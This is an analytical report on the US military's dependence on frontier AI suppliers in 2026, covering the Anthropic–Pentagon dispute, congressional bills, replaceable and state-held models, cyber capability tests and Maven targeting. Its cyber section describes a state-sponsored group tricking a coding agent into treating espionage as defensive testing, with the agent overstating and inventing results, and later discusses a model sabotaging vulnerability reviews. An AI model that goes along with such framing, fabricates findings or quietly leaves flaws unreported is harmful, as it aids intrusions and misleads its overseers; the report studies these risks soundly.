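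Google followed on 27 April, amending its existing contract to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. The full terms are classified. An anonymous source at the company, cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, said the two sides agreed the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The source also said Google has no veto over how the government uses the technology.

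The deal also obliges Google to help modify its AI, Tom's Hardware reported. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, yet it later licensed a general-purpose product for nearly any use. Turning down projects gives a supplier only limited control, because the customer can use the general-purpose model in a similar project without the supplier's involvement.

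### The suppliers' commercial interests

All four companies had money at stake. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its willingness to risk these losses is some evidence that it is sincere, although a company that presents itself as the careful developer also gains from being seen to keep its word.

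OpenAI and xAI won access to classified systems. OpenAI said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company, and that it opposed Anthropic's designation. Google stood to gain either way, because it owns part of Anthropic and its own model is helping to replace Anthropic's. The ownership disclosure in Anthropic's brief names Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies with 10 percent or more of Anthropic's stock.

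OpenAI and Google once set stricter limits than Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to let its AI be used for weapons or surveillance. Both companies loosened their limits without a court order or a threat under the Defense Production Act. Anyone who relies on suppliers to restrain the military has to account for how easily a supplier can do this when competitors are winning contracts.

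### Narrow limits, undisturbed operations and other suppliers

The case for Anthropic's limits is much stronger if they are narrow, they do not interrupt operations, and the Pentagon can use other suppliers.

There are only two exclusions, but their boundaries are not always clear. Many investigations fall between searching purchased data for one suspect, which is not mass surveillance, and profiling an entire city, which is. How narrow the limits are in practice depends on who interprets them in doubtful cases, which is why the disputed claim that Anthropic sought a say in operations matters so much.

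Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no instance in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's conduct is stronger evidence. According to Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon built Claude into its operations and expanded its use while both limits were in force. But we can infer little from this record about a future war in which commanders want Claude to run weapons that choose their own targets.

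By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In February, however, defense officials had admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. The trade associations supporting Anthropic agree. Their members use Claude to write code throughout their products and often cannot tell afterward which parts it wrote. TechNet and its partners raised this to show how much harm the designation does, but it also weakens the argument that a dissatisfied buyer can simply switch suppliers.

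The terms that other suppliers accepted create a further difficulty. If OpenAI's exclusions work as the company describes, the Pentagon cannot turn to OpenAI for the two uses that Anthropic refused. If the exclusions stop applying whenever the government considers a use lawful, the Pentagon can turn to OpenAI, and Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of those uses without preventing them.

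## Legislation, replaceable models and excluded uses as other answers

Several members of Congress want statutes, rather than suppliers' contracts or Pentagon policy, to set limits on military AI for every supplier and commander. Two researchers, Peng Wei and Wesley Shu, propose making each model so easy to replace that no supplier's terms could hold up a mission. Advocates of arms control and civilian protection argue that AI models should be barred from some uses, no matter who controls the models.

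### Limits set by Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI between March and June 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of three prohibitions, on nuclear launch, the tracking of people in the United States, and lethal force without human judgment. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill addresses similar issues and would require a senior official to approve a list of "high-consequence actions", as Gizmodo reported. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.

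The most influential bill came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defense. A one-page summary, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), pairs the same three prohibitions with an instruction to use military AI as fully as practicable. Operators would have to be able to switch a system off by hand until it was about as reliable as a crewed one. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of the bill's text into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy and authorizes spending for most defense activities.

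The House committee approved its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee then approved its own on 10 June by 18 to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The full House had passed its version by 29 July (Ioanes, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. The wording below dates from June and July, so the final law may differ. Most of it comes from Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed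 Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

| Subject | Version | Wording or effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Senate committee | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Liang |
| Lethal force | Senate committee | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Bloomberg Tax |
| Domestic surveillance | Senate committee | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States | Bloomberg Tax |
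| Human control and testing | Senate committee, section 1647 | Commanders must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force; reviews, realistic tests and a record of failures | Just Security |
| Chain of command | Senate committee, section 1653 | Regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command | Just Security |
| Doctrine | House, section 1089 | Doctrine for unmanned autonomous systems, with no specific safeguards beyond "compliance with safety and legal requirements" | Just Security |
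| Incidents | House, section 1502 | A program for reporting failures and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Just Security |
| Weapons policy | House, section 1524 | The Pentagon must update its autonomous weapons policy and cover AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force | Just Security |

Unlike a usage policy, a new statutory prohibition would bind every supplier's model at once under "any lawful use" contracts, with no further bargaining. A statute would also be harder for the Pentagon to undo. The human judgment rule currently exists only as a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, and Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a rule in the NDAA.

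The Senate's ban on lethal force is narrower than it sounds. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Congressional Research Service as saying that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean manual control. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Senate committee would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapon, but a weapon that picks its own targets could still be legal, though Anthropic's exclusion might well have ruled it out. However, the committee dropped a waiver in Slotkin's bill that would have let the defense secretary set the ban aside in "extraordinary circumstances", provided the system made no more errors than a human.

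The surveillance ban seems to cover Amodei's example of purchased records. Coons and Reed summarize it as a ban on "warrantless" tracking and profiling, and agencies buy such records without a warrant. But the ban applies only to the Pentagon, so civilian agencies could still do the same analysis, and it protects only people believed to be in the country. Liang found the committee's text less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

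Congress did much less about contract terms. In a press release, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) objected to punishing companies that resist demands to perform illegal acts, but the Pentagon's request to Anthropic covered only lawful acts. The bill's summary lists no protection for suppliers. In the House, an amendment responding to the dispute failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. A law that forbids certain uses doesn't settle whether a supplier may add its own limits, or whether it must keep supplying the model for every use that is still legal.

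Enforcement is another weak point. The Senate committee would assign realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Just Security points out that an operator who has to approve hundreds of recommended targets under time pressure may satisfy the rule on human judgment without exercising much judgment.

### Models the state can replace

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the same worry as the Pentagon, that a supplier's policies can narrow what a state is able to do. Their remedy is to change the system around the model. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authoritative control over six elements of any decision that AI supports:

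- Policy: which kinds of output may inform which actions.
- Routing: which model, backup or human reviewer receives each task.
- Version: when to freeze, upgrade, replace or roll back a model.
- Constraints: what the system refuses to do, and when it passes a case upward.
- Audit: the logs and records that let someone reconstruct a decision.
- Action: final approval, above all where the decision involves force.

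By this definition, a commander can approve every strike and still lack decision sovereignty, because the supplier may have determined which options the model offers. Wei and Shu identify five ways this can happen, none of which requires bad intent.

| Route | What happens | The design's response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy injection | The supplier puts restrictions into the model or the terms of service | The state keeps its own rules outside the model and can send the task elsewhere |
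| Version drift | An update changes the model's errors or its willingness to handle some requests | The state can freeze a version or return to an earlier one |
| Withdrawal leverage | The supplier can suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access | A substitute model, or a planned way of working with less |
| Audit asymmetry | Users cannot reconstruct why the model refused a request or altered an output | The state logs the model, version, prompts and human decisions |
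| Normative drift through convenience | Staff and buyers adjust their expectations to whatever the dominant model allows | Outputs go into a common format that does not depend on one model |

The design has six layers, which an analyst might use to find out whether a neighboring country's troop movements are unusual. The first layer takes in reports, records where each came from and grades the sources. The second uses one or more commercial models to produce summaries and possible explanations. The third, which the state owns, chooses the models, handles failures and puts the answers into a common format. The fourth checks the answers against the state's own rules and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. The fifth requires a designated official to approve or reject any action. The sixth logs the whole process so that investigators can retrace it.

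Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also promotes their framework, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose inner workings they keep as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it performs as described. Their most useful idea, which doesn't depend on the framework, is that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon would have had trouble answering yes in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on its classified systems.

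A state that owns the layers around a model still can't control the refusals trained into the weights. The state can write its own rules about what the system should refuse, and it can pass a refused task to a second model, but that helps only if the second model will do the task. Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms for much the same reason.

The state also has to own the layers in practice. Tech Policy Press notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, which discourages the Army from developing its own infrastructure and skills. A military that can switch models freely inside a contractor's platform depends on that contractor instead of the model supplier. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft might help a little. The committee says the draft would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, which the military needs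 to connect other companies' products.

Replacing a model also requires testing, and the Pentagon does not yet have a common standard for it. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it is not due until June 2027, with assessments of major systems due by January 2028. That timetable does not fit Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, and the extended deadlines for removing Claude suggest that replacing models is harder than the replaceable-model design implies.

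Wei and Shu's design would also settle one of the two disputes over use in Anthropic's favor. It requires that a model's output never directly trigger the use of force, so a state that adopted it in full would give up fully autonomous weapons run by these models. The Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic prohibit that use.

### Models the state can hold

A state that can replace one model with another still rents the models it uses. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments should hold the weights instead. Nobody can withdraw a model that the state runs on its own computers, and the state doesn't have to worry about the supplier's policies, finances or staff security clearances. Grogan therefore considers open-weight models the best suited to state control, even though they seem to be the least controlled kind.

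He also argues that the price of a capable model has collapsed. By his figures, training cost about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. In January 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that matched one of OpenAI's best at reasoning, for a reported training cost of under $6 million. Many states could afford to train their own model at that price, but the figure covers only the computing for the training. A state starting from nothing would also have to pay for researchers, earlier experiments and hardware, and compete with private companies for engineers.

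Downloading an existing model is far cheaper, but Grogan acknowledges that the leading open-weight reasoning models come mostly from China. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 already bans DeepSeek, along with certain other foreign AI products. A foreign developer could have trained a model to behave badly in circumstances that tests do not cover, and having the weights does not make such behavior easy to find. Adversaries can also download the same model and study its weaknesses.

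The best open models are still some months behind the best closed models, including in cyber operations, although Grogan wrote in March that open models had reached frontier performance. That delay may matter little for summarizing documents or planning deliveries, but it could matter a great deal in a contest between attackers and defenders, where each side's advantage may last only until the other catches up. A copy that the state holds also becomes outdated. The state must find the next version, adapt it, test it and supply the chips to run it, work that a commercial supplier would otherwise share.

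Owning a model assures the government of access better than any contract can, at least for the version it holds. But ownership does little to address concerns about how the government will use the model. If the government owns the weights and can retrain them, no outside company can refuse a use, and the only limits are those the government imposes on itself.

### Uses closed to every model

The first argument for excluding some uses altogether is that AI systems make mistakes. Just Security reports that in early tests of the Maven system, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 percent. That software predates today's frontier models, which are far more capable but can still fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

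Most military policies rely on a human to catch such mistakes. Advocates of civilian protection doubt that this works under pressure. People tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, and those who rely on it for long may lose the skill to judge for themselves. When a strike goes wrong, people are still legally responsible, but investigators may struggle to tell whether the cause was flawed data, a bad output or a careless operator. These problems arise whether the model belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state. For the most serious uses, therefore, a prohibition may protect people better than a requirement for oversight.

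Nuclear launch is the clearest example. In 2023, members of both parties sought to ban AI from making launch decisions, and the Senate committee's draft now contains such a ban. Liang notes that it would still allow AI to be used in targeting nuclear weapons, a use that Gillibrand's bill would prohibit. A president who made the final decision from a model's list of targets would comply with the ban, even if the model had shaped the choice.

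Militaries reply that adversaries will not abstain. Coons and Reed themselves warn that China and Russia are integrating AI into their forces at an accelerating pace, and that falling behind could cost the United States a decisive advantage. If an enemy's drones choose targets in a fraction of a second, a force that waits for human approval may lose the engagement. Even Amodei did not rule out autonomous weapons for good. An agreement to abstain would also be hard to verify, because a drone that needs human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

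This reply is persuasive for weapons that must react quickly, especially defensive ones. It is much weaker for domestic surveillance. China profiles its own citizens, but an American agency would gain no battlefield advantage by profiling Americans in response. The reply is also weak for nuclear launch, where a mistaken decision could be catastrophic and a few minutes of human judgment are worth more than speed. Gillibrand's bill partly reflects this difference by exempting defensive systems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. Some arms-control experts told the same outlet that such exemptions could make the bills ineffective. A military could also stretch the definition of "defensive".

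Better models will make these exclusions harder to maintain, because Slotkin's waiver and Coons and Reed's rule on manual shutdown both treat human performance as the standard for machines. Matching that standard may not protect civilians if AI also increases the number of strikes. A force that attacks ten times as many targets at the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes. An exclusion that ends when the machine becomes as accurate as a person would need a separate limit on the pace of strikes, and Just Security found none in the bills.

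The most common military uses also fall outside the proposed bans. Analysts would still be allowed to use a model to assemble intelligence, suggest targets and rank them, as long as a person makes the final decision. A commander could accept all three bans and still depend on a private supplier for that work, and for logistics and cyber operations.

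## Dependence in cyber operations

Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, so the 2026 dispute did not concern this work. A cyber force has more reason to worry about assured access than about usage terms. New models can complete tasks that their predecessors failed at a few months earlier, so a force that loses access may fall behind an adversary that keeps it. Cyber operations are therefore where military dependence on frontier models is most likely to appear.

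### The work a model can take over

Frontier models can search large programs for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an intruder could exploit. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Militaries want to find vulnerabilities in their own software to repair them, and in adversaries' software to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, whereas earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22. Fourteen of those 22 were highly severe, but the severity of the 271 is not public, so the larger count may overstate how much the danger has grown.

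Models can also help analyze and defend networks, for example by mapping how machines connect and searching their settings for errors. Over two weeks, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used a range of models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for faulty settings. They found and fixed several real problems. The UK government has begun similar trials for its wider defenses, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

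Defenders may gain less from this than attackers do. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if a model breaks something, but a defender who lets a model change a live system may take down the service it provides.

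Models can do part of the planning of a cyber operation by breaking a goal into steps and changing course when one fails. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the first publicly reported large-scale case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The human operators stepped in at only a few decision points, but also had to check the agent's reports because it overstated findings and invented some results.

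People still choose the targets, judge what would happen if the other side noticed, and authorize the operation. The models have also been weak at avoiding detection. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Military espionage may have to go unnoticed for years, so a model that breaks in reliably can still be unsuitable for much of it.

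### The UK test of December 2026

AISI tests cyber ability on "ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for its hardest range so far. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network with a weak route that the designers had planted.

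Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. The table combines run counts from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

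| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

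AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They may be a better guide to what an armed force could do, since a force that negotiates for a less restricted model is asking for roughly what AISI tested.

The other conditions make the result less informative about war. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, as a military network normally would, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once someone noticed. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer ways in. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports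 that they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence that a model can move through a network than that it can break in from outside.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure matters as much to the question of dependence as its successors' success. OpenAI released Sol in July, so a force that lost access to new models that month would have been left with a model that failed every attempt, while an adversary with the autumn models would have had ones that succeeded every time. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. A second set of tests found a smaller but still large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

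### What a lead of a few months is worth

Attackers can exploit a software vulnerability only until the maker fixes it and users install the fix. The side with the better AI model can find the vulnerability first, then either protect its own systems or keep the discovery to use against others. If it breaks into a network while its model is ahead, it may keep that access after its rivals catch up. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

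The delay between publishing a security fix and installing it has become more dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could work out usable attacks from Firefox security fixes before users had received the update. A defender with a stronger model has until the next open-weight release to find and fix the vulnerabilities that release will be able to exploit.

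Recent estimates of how much time that gives range from four to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber ability in October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that the gap had "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matched an open-weight model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June, though neither completed AISI's hardest cyber range.

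Open-weight models seem to trail by less in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the same Kimi model was 93 days behind on 3 December, by overall benchmark scores. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American force that refused to run Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind in general ability, though the difference may not be the same in cyber work.

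Counting in months can also hide how differently two models perform on the hardest tasks. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results. On a 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On 41 tasks built from recent flaws in one piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing the models' full ability rather than the products companies normally sell.

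On these figures, a cyber force that holds the weights of a downloaded model has roughly the abilities that closed models had half a year earlier. Those abilities may be enough to defend ordinary systems, but against a network as well protected as Zero Energy, the lag could determine whether an operation succeeds.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made a serious argument that the lead matters less than this. It appeared in June, when freely available models were already catching up, and later evidence from attacks partly supports it. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and attributed it largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber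 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals who look for any organization with outdated software don't need the best model. But a military usually has to get into one particular network, which the adversary may have secured well, so it has more use for the lead than most attackers do.

The lead also loses value as more defenders share it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports remarks that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made in November. He said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix may remove a vulnerability that an intelligence agency was saving for later use. An agency therefore has a second reason to want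 a new model early, which is to learn which vulnerabilities it is about to lose.

### Dependence on one supplier or on several

One American supplier's lead over another has been much shorter than the lead of closed models over open ones. AISI reported Mythos Preview's success in April, and by the start of May it had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of AISI's most difficult short challenges and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

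OpenAI already had an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks by then, so a cyber unit that could not use Mythos could, at least in principle, use a comparable model after a few weeks. This is much stronger evidence that the US military depends on American frontier models as a group than that it could not operate without Anthropic.

Switching between models can still be hard when their test scores are similar. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services to the US government, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the risk lies increasingly in the whole system: the model, its tools, the software that directs it and its freedom to act. The firm has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the United States must build and keep "cyber overmatch", or lasting superiority. But its point about systems is sound, and it applies equally to a military's own tools and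 an adversary's. A unit that has built and tested its tools around one model has to repeat much of that work when it switches to another.

### Mythos and the fear of sabotage

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a month after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had also ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic. Mythos Preview was the most capable cyber model that AISI had tested, and Anthropic decided who could use it. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected partners in critical industries. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good.

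US agencies wanted Mythos anyway. News reports that spring said the National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, was using it. The White House also held talks with Anthropic. Adopting a new model from the company is harder to reconcile with the removal order than continuing to use an older one during the phase-out would have been.

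By late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government was discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to deliver a model without corrupting it first. Judge Lin found that the Mythos talks, the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act and the continued contract negotiations were all inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

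The nature of the work strengthens her inference. A model that searches for vulnerabilities needs access to the code it checks, which may be some of the most sensitive code an agency has. A corrupted model could deliberately leave a flaw unreported or propose a repair that introduces another. An agency that seriously expected sabotage would have good reason to keep such a model away from its own defenses.

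The government could respond, however, that states sometimes buy from sources they distrust when nobody else has what they need, and limit the danger by controlling how they use what they buy. An agency can run Mythos on an isolated network and have its own experts confirm every vulnerability the model identifies. Nobody can check a model's output that carefully during a battle, so it would be reasonable to accept Anthropic's model for finding flaws but exclude it from weapons.

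This answer explains only some of the government's conduct. Checking the flaws a model reports does not reveal the ones it left out, and Trump's February order applied to every federal agency, whatever it used Claude for. If the danger depends on the task and on how well people can check the results, a narrower exclusion would have dealt with it. Despite Lin's view, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September on the parallel designation.

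### Early access to cyber models since Mythos

Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models works poorly for cyber operations, because suppliers hold back their most capable cyber models or release them with the relevant abilities restricted. Mythos Preview had no public release from which to count the 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it reserves a version that refuses fewer cyber tasks for approved security users in its Daybreak program.

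Thesis9 reports that OpenAI vets those users and continues to monitor them. A government agency that joined on the same terms would get a better model than the public, but OpenAI would still decide whether it kept access. A supplier that monitors for misuse could also learn about a secret American operation, in the same way that Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group on its own commercial service in 2025. A cyber force would therefore want a separate agreement or a copy of the model on its own network.

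Governments have also obtained early access for testing. AISI examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November. The testing gave the British government a few days' notice of what the model could do, but it did not give any armed force a right to use it.

In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the US administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, that lawmakers had criticized its approach as "ad-hoc", and that the companies had proposed ways to keep federal contracts flowing. Because the measures are secret, outsiders cannot know whether they include priority access for the military or intelligence agencies.

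The government has been more open about controlling who else gets the models. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone, including allied governments. A contract forbidding Anthropic to withdraw a model would not have prevented the shutdown, because the order came from the US government. Any American agency that relied on the ordinary commercial service would also have lost the models, but an agency running its own copy could have kept using it.

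## Dependence in targeting

In targeting, where a military chooses what to attack and with which weapon, a frontier model is one component of a larger system, whereas in cyber operations it can do much of the work itself. The Pentagon's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which US forces used throughout the 2026 war on Iran. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside it. Press reports often credit Claude with everything Maven does, which exaggerates how much the military depends on Anthropic and hides how much it depends on Palantir.

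### How Maven turns data into a target

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. One of the fullest public descriptions of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. For a target that appears during a battle, such as a missile launcher on a road, the targeting steps are roughly as follows.

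1. Data arrive. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and shows them on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since.
2. Computer vision labels objects. Software trained to recognize particular things in images finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
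3. The language model helps staff interpret the material. An officer can ask in plain English what else has moved in the area. The model can also work through documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest what the enemy intends and how to respond.
4. A user proposes the target by selecting the detection. Maven can also make suggestions. In Iran, according to the Washington Post, it suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance.
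5. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The Guardian reported that the software also considers stockpiles and past results, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.
6. People review the intelligence, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
7. The user sends the order and watches the result through the same interface.

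Most of the time is saved because people no longer move information by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Militaries can identify fixed sites over a longer period. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, US officials had been compiling potential targets in Iran for years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. A building on such a list may have been taken from an old intelligence file rather than detected by a computer.

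The language model's role in targeting is fairly narrow. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Retellings tend to lose this distinction. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the source for the Post and Guardian reports above, said that "the system" had suggested hundreds of targets and that the military had struck about 1,000. A later article in The Decoder said that Claude itself had suggested roughly 1,000. According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Anthropic's software to select targets in Iran.

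### The campaign in Iran

The war began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Claude stayed in Maven during the grace period, so the Pentagon started a major air campaign while still using a language model it had just decided to remove.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley, speaking at a conference in September, put the campaign total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

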